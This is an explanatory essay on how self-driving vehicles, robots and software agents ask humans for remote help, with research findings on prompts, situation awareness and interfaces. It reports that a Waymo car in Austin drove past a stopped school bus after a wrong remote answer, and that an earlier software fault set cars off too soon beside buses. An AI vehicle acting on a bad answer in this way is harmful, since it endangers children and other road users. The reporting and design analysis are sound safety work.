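Even carefully chosen helpers can judge only from the words and pictures they receive. A system has to choose which of its measurements to include in a help request and how to word the question. The wrong answer that a Waymo car received in Austin shows how much can depend on these choices, and how hard it is to establish afterwards what went wrong.

### The school bus in Austin

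At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. It had its strobing red lights on and two stop arms extended, the stop signs that swing out from the driver's side. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car and the vehicle behind it then drove past the extended stop arms without crashing.

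NTSB cites video evidence for this sequence, and the bus carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, but such cameras don't show what the agent saw. In its preliminary account, NTSB does not state whether the agent had live video or a still picture, which camera it came from, how long the agent looked at it, or whether the agent could answer "I can't tell".

Some press reports make claims that the investigators have not made. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) states a cause, although NTSB is still determining one. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but NTSB does not say why the car asked.

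### What could explain the answer

The prompt was badly worded. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could be an answer to either question. "Signals" could mean the red lights, the amber warning lights that come before them or the turn indicators. The prompt also left out what the car would do with the answer, and it left out the stop arms, which are easier to recognize in a picture than a flashing lamp. But someone who could clearly see a school bus with two stop signs sticking out of it would hardly answer "No" because of the wording, so the wording probably did harm only if something else was wrong too.

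The agent may have had a poor view. The car was facing east less than an hour after sunrise, so low sun could have shone into its forward cameras, although NTSB does not mention glare. Passing vehicles could have briefly hidden the side of the bus. Still pictures can also miss a strobe's flashes. If a strobe is lit 20% of the time (an invented figure), a single still shows it dark in 80% of cases, and five stills taken at unrelated moments all show it dark in 33%. A few seconds of smooth video would almost certainly show it flashing. School Bus Fleet cites a local report that Waymo and the school district are running tests to better understand the lighting patterns of stop arms. The tests are consistent with a visibility problem, but they may concern the car's own software. A dark strobe wouldn't explain why the agent missed the stop arms themselves.

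The agent may also have been inattentive, though nothing published supports this or rules it out. An agent who glanced at traffic flowing past a bus might have assumed that the bus was parked. Passing traffic is weak evidence of that in Austin, where the school district reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the 2025–26 school year, most of them by human drivers.

Network delays are usually short, so a slow connection alone is an unlikely cause. The images could still have been out of date if the software attached a picture taken when it first detected the bus, before the driver switched on the lights. The agent was in Michigan, which rules out the explanation that depends on the agent being overseas.

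The car's software may also have contributed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, describes an earlier fault in which cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again too soon. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains that the software could determine that a car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and move it to clear the road, without any input from a helper. Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025, and in January the car waited for an answer before it moved. It is unclear whether the "No" alone made the car move or whether the software was already close to moving it.

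On 9 November 2026 the agency announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update, and that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query opens an examination and does not establish a defect. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Neither article reports how many incidents involved a remote agent answering a question, so the query may have little to do with help requests.

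In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final NTSB report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing the root cause before then. Designers don't have to wait, because the precautions against each explanation take little effort. The car could have sent a short timestamped clip and asked, "Are the red lights on this bus flashing, or is a stop arm out? If you answer no, the car will drive past." This question also has two parts, but a yes to either should keep the car where it is, so the helper need not specify which. A third button, "I can't tell", would let a helper with a poor view answer honestly.

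### What the helper has to understand

Psychologists call a person's grasp of a changing scene situation awareness. The most widely cited model, by Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels:

1. Perception means noticing what is present. In Austin, this included the bus, its lights and its stop arms.
2. Comprehension means understanding what these things mean together, namely that children are boarding and traffic must stop.
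3. Projection means predicting what will happen next, for instance that a child may cross in front of the bus.

A helper who fails at the first level will usually fail at the others. The prompt in Austin covered only perception, and the car had to handle the other levels.

A driver builds up this understanding throughout a trip. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) points out that a remote helper "drops in" to a scene without having seen what led up to it. The helper may also come straight from another task. One expert interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) stressed that remote operation pays only if operators do something else, such as monitoring the fleet, while they wait.

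The review by Mutzenich and colleagues collects measurements of how long people need to understand a scene. The first four rows below come from driving studies, and the last two from field trials in which a remote operator helped semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain.

| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the positions of cars on a three-lane road after watching a video | 7–20 seconds |
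| Judge the relative speeds of those cars | 20 seconds or more |
| Become aware of a hidden or developing hazard | About 8 seconds |
| Feel safe enough to take over a simulated car | About 12 seconds |
| Understand a stuck vehicle that reports a failed plan | About 29 seconds |
| Understand a stuck vehicle that cannot name the cause | About 162 seconds |

The last two figures are the most useful for designing a help request, because naming the cause appears to save the helper more than two minutes. Part of that difference probably has another source, since a vehicle can more easily name the cause of a simple failure, such as a route that proved too bumpy, and the unexplained failures may therefore have been harder to understand. But saving even a fraction of that time would justify including a sentence of explanation in the request.

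An answer given in five seconds is not necessarily careless. People recognize the gist of a picture in a fraction of a second, which may be enough to see whether a car door is open. Predicting whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb takes longer. A system can allow for this by first coming to a safe stop. Parr, Harvey and colleagues argue in *Investigating levels of remote operation in high-level on-road autonomous vehicles* (2024) that such a stop gives the remote operator time to understand an incident, whereas an operator could hardly contribute anything useful in the first moments after a collision.

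Helpers also miss things on video, and sometimes report things that were not there. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich et al., 2021), ten ordinary British drivers watched eight silent videos filmed from a moving car. When each video stopped, they described what was happening and what would happen next. A minority never mentioned an abandoned refuse truck on the verge, whose driver might have been walking along the road ahead. Some overestimated the car's speed. One described a roundabout that did not exist, and another wrongly reported that a car had flashed its lights. A third said he had indicated before passing a parked vehicle. The video could not have shown this, and he apparently added it because drivers are supposed to indicate.

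The experiment also tested whether more video helps. Half of the videos had a rear view in the corner, but the rear view made no clear difference to the descriptions. One participant ignored it at first because they did not know what it was, and another used it only to see how many cars were waiting behind.

The experiment tested ten untrained people, so it cannot establish how often a professional helper would miss a truck. Participants may also have noticed more than they mentioned, since one reported 90% less than another about the same scenes. Still, the results agree with a 2001 finding, cited in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), that remote observers who relied on video did poorly at identifying objects and keeping their bearings. A system should therefore point out the object it is asking about and send measurements of what people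 judge badly from a screen, such as speed, distance and the width of a gap.

### Words that lead to the right action

A picture with the box outlined still needs a question. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, developed a method for choosing one. Their robots assembled IKEA tables and sometimes failed, for instance because a leg lay out of reach. Robots had previously used models of word meanings to work out what action a person's sentence called for. Tellex and colleagues ran such a model in reverse, starting with the action and searching for the sentence most likely to make a person carry it out. The method has five steps:

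1. The software keeps a list of facts about the scene, such as whether a robot is holding a leg. Before and after each action, it compares these facts with what the plan requires. A mismatch counts as a failure.
2. It works out what a person could do to correct the mismatch, such as handing over the white leg that lies on the black table.
3. It builds candidate sentences from a small grammar with a few verbs, objects and prepositions.
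4. It estimates how a listener would interpret each candidate in that particular room and chooses the one most likely to produce the right action.
5. The robot speaks the sentence and waits up to 60 seconds. If the person solves the problem, it says thank you and carries on. Otherwise it moves to another part of the assembly.

The fourth step uses this score:

score of a request = fit with the intended action / total fit with all possible actions

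In the notation of the paper, Λ is the request, M is the scene, and Γ is one way of matching the words to objects and actions. Φ stands for the words and that interpretation matching each other, and γ* is the action the robot wants:

h(Λ) = Σ p(Φ | Γ, Λ, M) over interpretations Γ with action γ* / Σ p(Φ | Γ′, Λ, M) over all interpretations Γ′

An invented example shows why the denominator matters. One white leg lies on the black table and another lies on the floor, and the robot needs the one on the table. "Give me the white leg" fits both equally well, say 0.9 each, so its score is 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" fits the intended leg at 0.8 and the other at 0.1, so its score is 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89. A robot that considered only the fit with the intended action would choose the first sentence, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. It would tend to be brief and ambiguous,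 because extra phrases can only lower that fit. The full score favours extra words if they rule out a wrong interpretation.

Tellex and colleagues tested the requests online. People saw a picture of a scene, read a request and chose which of five videos showed the action it called for.

| Request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% |
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
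| Best fit with the intended action only | 52% |
| Full score, with a model of the listener | 64% |
| Written by the researchers for each case | 94% |

A robot that said only "Help me" did no better than one that said nothing. Modelling the listener improved the robot's requests, but they still worked far less well than requests written by people, mostly because they were still ambiguous. For example, many people confused the leg "near" the table with the leg "under" it.

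In a second test, 16 people worked on a task of their own while robots nearby asked for help. Half heard only "Please help me" and half heard the targeted requests. The share of interventions without errors was 57% with the vague request and 78% with the targeted ones. People who heard the targeted requests also responded faster (in 25 seconds instead of 33) and solved more of the problems (80% instead of 70%), but these two differences could have been due to chance. The vague request was also easy to improve on, and the researchers did not include the template requests in this test. Participants who heard "Please help me" complained that they didn't know what was wrong or even which robot had the problem. Some participants asked the robots questions, which the robots could not answer.

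A successor, *Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans*, lets a robot also refer to the past, so it can identify a cup by where it used to be. This would help in the yard, where a worker may remember "the box that was on the loading ramp this morning" better than a box identified by its grid position.

Language models remove the need for a small hand-written grammar. Ren and colleagues' kitchen robot already uses a language model to write the options a person chooses from. A designer can also apply the idea behind the 2014 score using two models. The first proposes twenty wordings, and the second, which receives the picture but not the intended action, chooses an action for each. The robot sends the wording that most reliably leads to the right choice. If both models come from the same family, however, the second may interpret the first's wording more accurately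 than a person would, so the designer should test the winning requests on people, as Tellex and colleagues did.

### A minimum message

These findings suggest that every help request should identify the sender, since people who hear "help me" may not know which machine is stuck. The request should contain one specific question and the reason for asking it, which may save the helper much of the time spent on diagnosis. The evidence should show the object in question and the time of recording. The request should also list the possible answers and their consequences, because an agent who knows that "No" will let a car beside a school bus proceed has good reason to check again before answering. Finally, it should state how long an answer will remain useful and what will happen if nobody answers.

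Suppose the box in the factory yard turns out to be too heavy for the vehicle to push. At 1:55 p.m., five minutes before the early shift ends, the vehicle could send this message:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Sender | Vehicle 7, north lane, beside the footpath |
| Question | May Vehicle 7 cross the solid line and use 12 metres of the footpath? |
| Reason for asking | A box blocks the lane and did not move when pushed gently. Crossing the line needs permission. The sensors often miss people behind wire fences. |
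| Evidence | Photo of the box, taken at 1:54; live view of the footpath and fence; map with the proposed path |
| Options | **Yes:** the vehicle crosses at walking pace, in about ten seconds. **No:** it waits for a yard worker, for about five minutes. **Can't tell:** the request goes to the safety manager. |
| Deadline | 1:58 p.m. People fill the footpath from 2 p.m. |
| Without an answer | The vehicle stays behind the box and calls a yard worker. |

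The vehicle can fill in most of this from its own records, but the warning about fences has to come from its developers, because a machine cannot report people it has failed to detect. The developers have to list the vehicle's known weaknesses and attach the relevant ones to each kind of question. The shift times have to come from the yard's timetable. A permission that arrives at 1:59 should have no effect, because the question was about an empty footpath.

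The vehicle should also report when it no longer needs help. One expert consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* emphasized that a remotely driven car must notify the operator when it can drive itself again. In the yard, for example, a worker may move the box while the safety manager is still studying the map.

A software agent can use the same form. Suppose a coding agent wants to delete an old database to free up space. It should name the database, explain that no program has opened it for 14 months, and warn that it cannot tell whether the law requires the company to keep the records. It should also state whether a backup exists and offer to move the data to cheaper storage. If it asked only "May I proceed?", the helper would have almost no information to base a decision on. There is probably no deadline, and without an answer the agent should leave the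 database alone and continue with other work.

### More context or a faster answer

The message from Vehicle 7 takes about half a minute to read in full, and watching the live view takes longer. Whether to send more evidence depends on how much of the helper's time it takes and how many errors it prevents. Suppose, as in the earlier yard example, that each second of delay counts as a loss of 0.05 units and a wrong answer as a loss of 100 units. A clip that takes ten seconds to watch then adds a loss of 0.5 units, so it is worth sending if it lowers the chance of a wrong answer by more than half a percentage point. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of only 5 units, the clip has to lower that chance by more than ten percentage points.

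How much to send also depends on the helper. A forklift driver who passes the footpath every day doesn't need the map, but an agent in another city does. The vehicle can send everyone the question, the picture and the consequences first, and make the rest available to those who want it. The warning about fences belongs at the top despite its length, because a helper who doesn't know about the problem won't think to look for the warning.

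More data can also distract. The drivers who watched videos with a rear view had more to look at but did not clearly understand more. A helper who receives eight camera views has to find the relevant one before starting on the question. The system has already identified the object that caused the trouble, so it should send the view that shows that object best, and a wider view in case it has missed something important. In Austin, a tight crop of the red lights would have left out the children and perhaps the stop arms.

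### Whether to show the machine's guess

The vehicle usually has a best guess, such as "probably an empty box, 70%". Sharing it could save time and direct the helper's attention to the right details, but it could also anchor the helper, pulling their judgement towards the guess even when it is wrong. The man who remembered indicating before a manoeuvre shows how easily an expectation can fill a gap in what someone saw. That experiment did not include guesses from a machine, but a stated guess also creates an expectation. A machine helper may have the same weakness, since Yuan and colleagues warn that language models tend to approve plausible but wrong actions.

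Whether showing helpers the system's guess improves their answers depends on how often the guess is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that helpers are right 95% of the time without a guess, 99% with a correct guess and 70% with a wrong one. If the guess is right in 95% of cases, showing it raises their accuracy to 97.6%. If it is right in only 80% of cases, their accuracy falls to 93.2%. The guess neither raises nor lowers accuracy when it is right about 86% of the time. A system asks for help mainly when it is unsure, so many of the guesses it sends will have a lower chance than that of being right, even if the system is right 99% of the time overall.

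Hiding the guess also lets the system treat the helper's answer as separate evidence. Suppose a car estimates a 70% chance that a bus's signals are active, and a helper who is right 98% of the time says they are not. If their errors are independent, the chance that the signals are active falls to 4.5%. If the car had started at 95%, the chance would still be 28% after the same answer, and the car should stay where it is and ask someone else. A helper who has seen the guess and partly copied it adds less information than this calculation assumes.

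The vehicle should therefore usually ask first and reveal its guess afterwards. If the two answers differ, it can show the helper the detail behind its guess, such as an outline around a stop arm, and ask for a second look. This takes extra time only when they disagree. It works less well if the helper learns to take the request as a sign of a wrong answer and changes the answer every time. Occasionally asking for a second look after an agreement would prevent this.

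Any question the system asks reveals some of what it believes. An autonomous vehicle that asks "Is the box empty?" tells the helper that the object is a box. If the vehicle is unsure of that, "What is this object?" is safer, though a helper will take longer to answer it. A list of options also limits what the helper considers, so it should include "none of these", and the vehicle should not always put the answer it rates most likely at the top.

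An operator can measure how seeing the system's guess affects its staff by replaying recorded requests and showing the guess to a randomly chosen half of the staff. The recordings should include many wrong guesses, and the operator should count staff errors separately for right and wrong guesses. Otherwise, a better average could hide a few serious errors, such as an agent agreeing that a stopped school bus is merely parked.

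### Cameras and the people in view

A car that sends video of a school bus also sends video of children, who haven't agreed to be filmed. The agent in Austin needed to see the lights and stop arms, but not the children's faces. The simplest way to protect privacy is to send less data: a few seconds of video instead of a continuous stream, only from the camera that faces the problem, and with no sound unless the question is about sound. For the inside of the car, Mutzenich and colleagues suggest a call button for passengers instead of continuous audio monitoring.

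Blurring faces before transmission protects people's privacy and keeps them in the scene, but it can also remove useful evidence. Some participants in the video experiment predicted what people would do from small cues, such as which way someone's head was turned. A helper deciding whether a pedestrian has noticed the car needs the same cue. The software could blur faces by default and let the helper uncover one when the question is about that person's intentions, recording who did so and why. Faces would stay blurred for a question about the box in the yard.

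Deleting the images immediately would protect bystanders best, but it would make a wrong answer impossible to investigate. An operator could keep exactly what the helper saw for a limited period, restrict access to it, and keep it longer only after an incident or complaint. In the Austin case, such a record would show whether the stop arms were visible in the agent's picture.

Privacy also depends on who receives the request. A control centre can train its staff and log their access, but those safeguards don't cover a passer-by, who can photograph the screen. A delivery robot that asks a stranger to move a bicycle should show the bicycle and leave out the customer's name and address. A coding agent has to take similar care when it posts a question to a shared channel, because the error log that explains its problem may also contain passwords or customer records.

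## What interfaces the system needs

At 1:55 p.m., Vehicle 7 is ready to send its question about the footpath, and an answer will be useful for only three minutes. The safety manager needs a screen that shows the question and a way to send a reply that the vehicle can carry out. When a reply arrives, the vehicle has to determine who sent it and whether to act on it.

### One request from start to finish

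| Step | In the factory yard | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The box does not move, and the only way round it crosses the solid line | Software that recognizes a failed plan, and a safe state to wait in |
| Compose | The vehicle fills in the question, photo, map and deadline | Access to its own cameras, map and recent history |
| Send | The safety manager accepts the request | A radio link, a list of helpers and a confirmation |
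| Display | The manager sees the question, the box and the footpath | A screen that puts the problem at the centre |
| Answer | The manager presses "Yes" | Buttons, a drawing tool or driving controls |
| Check | The vehicle verifies the sender, the time and the path | Proof of identity, a clock and working sensors |
| Act | It crosses at walking pace and reports that it has finished | A planner that can use the answer and stop halfway |
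| Record | It stores what it asked, showed, received and did | One log that covers the vehicle and the helper |

To compose the message, the vehicle needs full use of its own equipment. If the developers wrote the side camera's code only to keep the vehicle in its lane, other programs may be unable to send the manager a picture from it. Marron and colleagues therefore want all parts of the software to have access to the sensors and motors. They also want the system to test its components in advance, so that it finds a broken camera before a helper needs the picture.

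*Mapping Of Intelligent Transport Systems To Remote Support Agents* (Magzimof and Parunakian, 2021), a patent application for the remote-driving company Phantom Auto, describes how to send a request for help. A server forwards the request to suitable helpers and opens a session only after at least one confirms. The confirmation lets the vehicle tell whether a helper is still thinking or nobody has seen the request.

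The server can also connect several helpers to one vehicle, which follows whichever stream of commands arrives with the least delay. This could work if the helpers steer almost identically, but if one passes the box on the left and another on the right, switching between them could steer the vehicle into the box. For helpers that work differently, the application proposes a program that derives a consensus command. That program would have to choose a side, because averaging left and right would send the vehicle straight ahead into the box.

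*Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) presents a tablet screen for people who help automated cars. Most of the screen shows the car and its surroundings from behind and above, with a red circle around the obstacle. A bar at the top shows the local traffic rules and whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control. A menu at the side offers commands that suit the situation, and a second tab lists all the others in case the software has misdiagnosed the problem. Experts who tried the design warned that live video attracts so much attention that a helper may miss a warning at the edge of the screen. Vehicle 7's warning about wire fences should therefore appear on the picture of the fence.

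### How much control an answer passes over

A reply can range from a single word to a continuous stream of steering commands. The table orders five kinds of reply by how much of the vehicle's movement the helper decides. The delays listed are rough estimates for a vehicle that has stopped to ask.

| Answer | Example | Delay it tolerates | Errors it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Approving the vehicle's plan | Seconds to minutes, if the vehicle looks again before moving | Approving a bad plan |
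| Choice among options | Labelling an object as fixed, moving or harmless | Seconds to minutes, unless the object changes | Choosing a wrong label, or the best of several bad options |
| Drawn path or waypoints | A line around a stalled car | Several seconds, while the gap stays open | Leading the vehicle over a kerb or into a closing gap |
| Immediate command | "Forward a little" | About a second at walking pace | Moving too far, or twice |
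| Direct driving | Steering, braking and accelerating | A fraction of a second | Any driving mistake |

These estimates depend on how far things move before an answer takes effect. If a "yes" arrives late, a parked vehicle can check its surroundings again before acting on it, but braking late cannot undo the distance a moving vehicle has already travelled.

Commands are hard to place in this order. "Bypass from left" leaves the path and timing to the car, so it gives the operator less control than a drawn line does, but "Forward a little" moves the car at once. An expert in Tener and Lanir's study also distinguished between giving the car a decision to carry out and triggering an immediate action.

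Motional illustrates path drawing with a car whose way through an intersection is blocked by another vehicle. Together with the company's letter to Senator Markey, its account gives these steps:

1. The car waits until it is clear that the other vehicle is not going to move.
2. It connects to a remote agent and sends the context and a proposed plan.
3. The agent approves the plan or draws a line around the obstacle.
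4. The car checks its surroundings again as it sets off, and does not proceed if something is in the way.
5. It follows the line until it is clear of the obstacle, then continues its trip.

The line tolerates delay because it sets where the car goes but not exactly when. A slow enough vehicle can also tolerate some delay when it is steered remotely, so Motional's argument that remote steering would require zero latency and a constant high-quality connection is too strict as a general rule.

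Motional also trains its software on the drawn paths, so that the software can later propose a path for an agent to approve. Someone should review the paths before the software learns from them. The company is confident in them because they worked on real roads, but a path that cuts across a footpath also works if nobody is walking there.

Waymo's agents can also suggest paths, which the car may reject or postpone. In an example from Waymo's letter, the car waits to follow a suggested path because it has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way. When the road is clear, the car backs up to make space. The agent then suggests rejoining traffic, and the car does so. Letting the agent suggest the path and the car decide when to follow it is a good division of work if the car's view is more recent than the agent's.

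Tesla's remote staff have tools from most of this range. According to Tesla's letter, they can advise the car, change its destination or path, and nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. If all else fails, they can drive it themselves to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. They may take over only at 2 mph or less (elsewhere the letter requires a stationary car), and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. The speed limit reduces the harm from mistakes but does not prevent them. The software checks the connection and the state of the car before it accepts any command.

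A helper's answer can be dangerous even when it gives the helper little control over the vehicle. Suppose a helper labels the box in the yard as "free space". The vehicle may then ignore the box, even though its collision check would otherwise have made it stop. If the helper draws a wrong path instead, the collision check still works. A label should therefore apply to only one object and for a short time, and the vehicle should still approach slowly and stop if it detects resistance.

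A different weakness of immediate commands is that the vehicle may execute one twice. If the network loses the acknowledgement of "forward one metre", the control centre may resend the command and the vehicle may move two metres. The system can prevent this by numbering each command and executing each number only once. A drawn path is less vulnerable, because a vehicle that receives the same line twice still ends up in the same place.

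### Guiding a vehicle compared with driving it

A helper who gives commands doesn't have to steer, and the car can deal with the delay itself. Guiding should therefore be safer and take less effort than remote driving. The available studies only partly support this, because most tested interfaces without a real vehicle.

Tener and Lanir recruited 14 experts, 12 of whom had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army. In video calls of about 90 minutes, the experts clicked through a prototype of 175 still screens to deal with a busy junction, a fixed obstacle and police vehicles blocking a road. The prototype's commands came from an earlier project, *Design of a High Level Guidance User Interface for Teleoperation*, which interviewed 14 experts and asked 17 experienced operators what commands they would use.

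All but one of the 14 experts considered commands a realistic and desirable way to control a vehicle. One guessed that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten. Four preferred a steering wheel for the busy junction. One of the four said that if a motorcycle appeared, she would want to immediately change what the car was doing. Tener and Lanir's design therefore puts a wheel, pedals and a tablet at the same workstation.

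The experts also found some commands too vague. They could not tell from "Progress slowly" whether the car would move a fixed distance and stop, or keep going. One expert suggested showing the distance on the screen before the car moves.

On a usability scale from 1 (best) to 7, the prototype scored 2.8, almost exactly the average of 21 other studies that used the same questionnaire. It scored slightly worse than average on the quality of its information. Nobody in the study did any driving, so these scores do not show that commands work better than remote driving. Tener and Lanir leave that comparison to a later study. They also note that a helper has to watch the car carry out each command, so it is unclear how much time commands save.

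DLR has taken a similar approach. When it presented its prototype workstation in 2022, it still listed as open questions how long a request takes on average and how quickly an operator can grasp the vehicle's position. It also developed a touch-screen interface for automated shuttles, which lets an operator select a shuttle, talk to passengers and adjust the route. Control-centre professionals tried a clickable version with recorded videos, and a further study simulated requests for help. The interface scored well for usability and acceptance in both studies. Like Tener and Lanir's scores, these show that professionals would accept such a screen, but they don't show whether professionals would solve problems faster with it than with a steering wheel.

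*Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) comes closest to a direct comparison, though it used a miniature vehicle. It compared a steering wheel with two interfaces on which people entered the path and the speed separately, one with a mouse and keyboard and the other with a touchscreen. People preferred separate entry, but it was slower than the steering wheel. The extra time may be acceptable in the yard, where the vehicle is standing still, but on a busy street it also delays everyone behind the car.

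In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml compared three ways of guiding a car without driving it: labelling the obstacle, drawing a path and tapping waypoints. Eighteen people aged 19 to 35 used all three methods on each of six recorded traffic scenes. The table shows the averages. Workload runs from 1 (low) to 21, and a higher usability score is better.

| Method | Time per request | Workload | Usability |
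|---|---|---|---|
| Label the obstacle | 28 seconds | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Draw a path | 34 seconds | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Tap waypoints | 36 seconds | 6.2 | 4.8 |

The differences in time could have been due to chance. Labelling caused significantly less workload than the other two methods, and participants rated drawing as significantly more usable than tapping waypoints, their least favourite method. The paper's abstract, however, reports no significant differences in workload or usability, so these results need confirmation. The scenes were recordings, so no car followed the answers, and a quick label may have been wrong.

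Better software can also make remote driving easier. *Advice Provision in Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Trabelsi, Shabat and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that advises a remote driver on overtaking a slow vehicle and passing a traffic light. In a simulator, the advice reduced the drivers' mental load and improved their driving. A fair comparison should therefore include such help for the remote driver too, and measure the time from the request until the vehicle is moving normally again.

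### Interfaces for people nearby

A yard worker has no workstation, so the vehicle has to carry the whole interface. Speech is the quickest to use because the worker needs no instructions and can keep both hands free. It fails beside a loud machine or if the vehicle doesn't support the worker's language. A screen can show which box the question is about and provide large reply buttons, but the worker must be close enough to read it.

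Lights are visible from farther away but convey less. People can see from hazard lights that a vehicle has stopped, but not that it needs someone to move a box. A light is more useful once a helper has arrived. For example, a lamp labelled "wheels locked" could stay lit while it is safe to reach in front of the vehicle. The lamp should go out if the lock fails, so that the helper doesn't think it is still safe.

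The printed sticker that Marron and colleagues suggest is the only part of this interface that needs no power. It should carry the vehicle's number, a telephone number that someone answers at any hour, the position of the stop button and a warning about parts people should not touch. The sticker cannot show what has just gone wrong. Electronic paper partly solves this, because it keeps its last image when the power fails. A vehicle with a failing battery could use it to leave a message such as "Battery empty, brakes on".

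Passengers can also help on the spot. Tesla's staff can talk over a two-way audio link with riders who ask for help. Tener and Lanir suggest that a passenger could describe something the cameras do not show or get out and move a branch, but they warn that some passengers are children, ill or drunk. A car should therefore ask a passenger for information before asking them to do anything, and let a remote agent decide whether it is safe for them to get out.

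A passenger could also direct the car for the last stretch of a trip. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Solutions for the Final 100m*, 16 people did this in virtual reality using a joystick, gestures, speech, a tablet or their gaze. These methods were usable, but people preferred a steering wheel, even though controlling the car directly caused the highest workload. Their preference is weak evidence of what an untrained passenger can do safely.

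Bystanders also need a way to give help that the vehicle has not requested. The simplest is a stop button on each side of the vehicle, within a wheelchair user's reach. Pressing it should stop the vehicle and open a voice connection to the control centre. The vehicle can then send the centre an ordinary help request with the bystander's words and a picture attached. A worker who has seen oil on the ramp can report it without learning any commands, and the centre can decide how it affects the route.

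The control centre also needs a channel that the vehicle monitors at all times, since the centre may have to stop a vehicle that has detected no problem. Such a message isn't a reply to a request from the vehicle, so the vehicle has less to check it against. The vehicle should accept an order to stop through this channel more readily than an order to move.

### Software agents that pause and resume

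The coding agent asking to delete an old database can wait more easily than a car, because it is not blocking anyone. But its helper may not answer until after the weekend, when the program is no longer running. Before it asks, the agent therefore has to save the task, the steps it has completed, the exact command it would run and the number of the question. When approval arrives, the software loads this information, checks that the database has not changed and runs the command once.

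A software agent can repeat actions when it resumes, a problem self-driving cars don't have. In LangGraph, a common toolkit for building agents, a paused step restarts from its beginning when someone answers the agent's question. If the agent emailed the database's users before asking for permission in the same step, it will email them again. Developers can avoid this by having the agent ask at the start of the step, or by making the action safe to repeat.

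The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language-model applications to outside tools, defines a message for such questions, called an elicitation request. Its designers introduced it in June 2025. A tool sends the application a short text and a description of the form it wants the user to fill in. The fields have to be simple, such as text, a number, yes or no, or a choice from a list. The application shows the form and returns one of three results:

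- **Accept:** the user has filled in the form, and the data are attached.
- **Decline:** the user has explicitly refused.
- **Cancel:** the user has closed the form without deciding.

In the database case, the agent should look for another way to free up space if the request is refused, but it may ask again later if the form is cancelled, because nobody has made a decision.

The November 2025 revision added a second mode, in which the tool sends the user to a web page. Tools must use this mode for passwords and other secrets, to keep them out of the application and the language model. The protocol changes often, so developers should check which revision both sides of a connection support.

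An elicitation request covers only part of the exchange. The tool sends the request, so an agent using the tool needs a separate way to ask when it is unsure itself. The standard form also can't include a picture, so Vehicle 7 could send its question and three options this way but would have to link to the live view of the footpath. The application must still save the agent's state.

### When the system can judge the reply

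All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because a Waymo car in Austin acted on the wrong answer about a school bus. Both could be right if the cars check for collisions but not for every other danger. Motional's car refuses to move when an object is in its path, and Waymo's car waits for a cyclist. The Austin car passed the bus without hitting anything, so a collision check alone might not have rejected the answer.

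A system can judge a reply if its check uses evidence other than the evidence that made it unsure. Vehicle 7 could ask four different questions in the yard:

| Question | What the vehicle can check |
|---|---|
| Which way round the box? | Its laser scanner can measure whether the suggested path is free |
| Is the box empty? | It can push gently and stop if the box resists |
| Is anyone behind the wire fence? | Almost nothing, because its sensors often miss people there |
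| May I use the footpath? | Who gave permission and under which conditions, but not whether the decision was wise |

Suppose, in an invented example, that 2 out of 100 answers are wrong and that the vehicle's check wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. If the check uses separate evidence and catches 90% of wrong answers, it lets 0.2 wrong answers through. If it relies on the same doubtful sensor and catches only 10%, it lets 1.8 through. Both checks also reject about 5 correct answers, so the second causes almost as much delay as the first but prevents hardly any errors. For a question like the one about the fence, the vehicle would do better to ask for another camera's view or a second helper.

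Tener and Lanir propose that when the car and the helper disagree, the helper should prevail over a logical constraint, such as a solid line or a shadow that the car has mistaken for an obstacle, while the car should prevail if there is a physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle. This works for the solid line, because the car classifies it as a traffic rule and not an object. It does not work for the shadow, because the car has classified it as a physical obstacle and so cannot determine which half of the proposal applies.

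In such cases, the car's response can depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. If the object might be a shadow or a shallow puddle, the car can accept the helper's answer, creep forward and stop if the wheels start to drop. If it might be a person lying on the road, the car should stay where it is, however confident the helper sounds. This means the car may sometimes wait unnecessarily for someone to come and check an object that turns out to be harmless, such as a pile of clothes.

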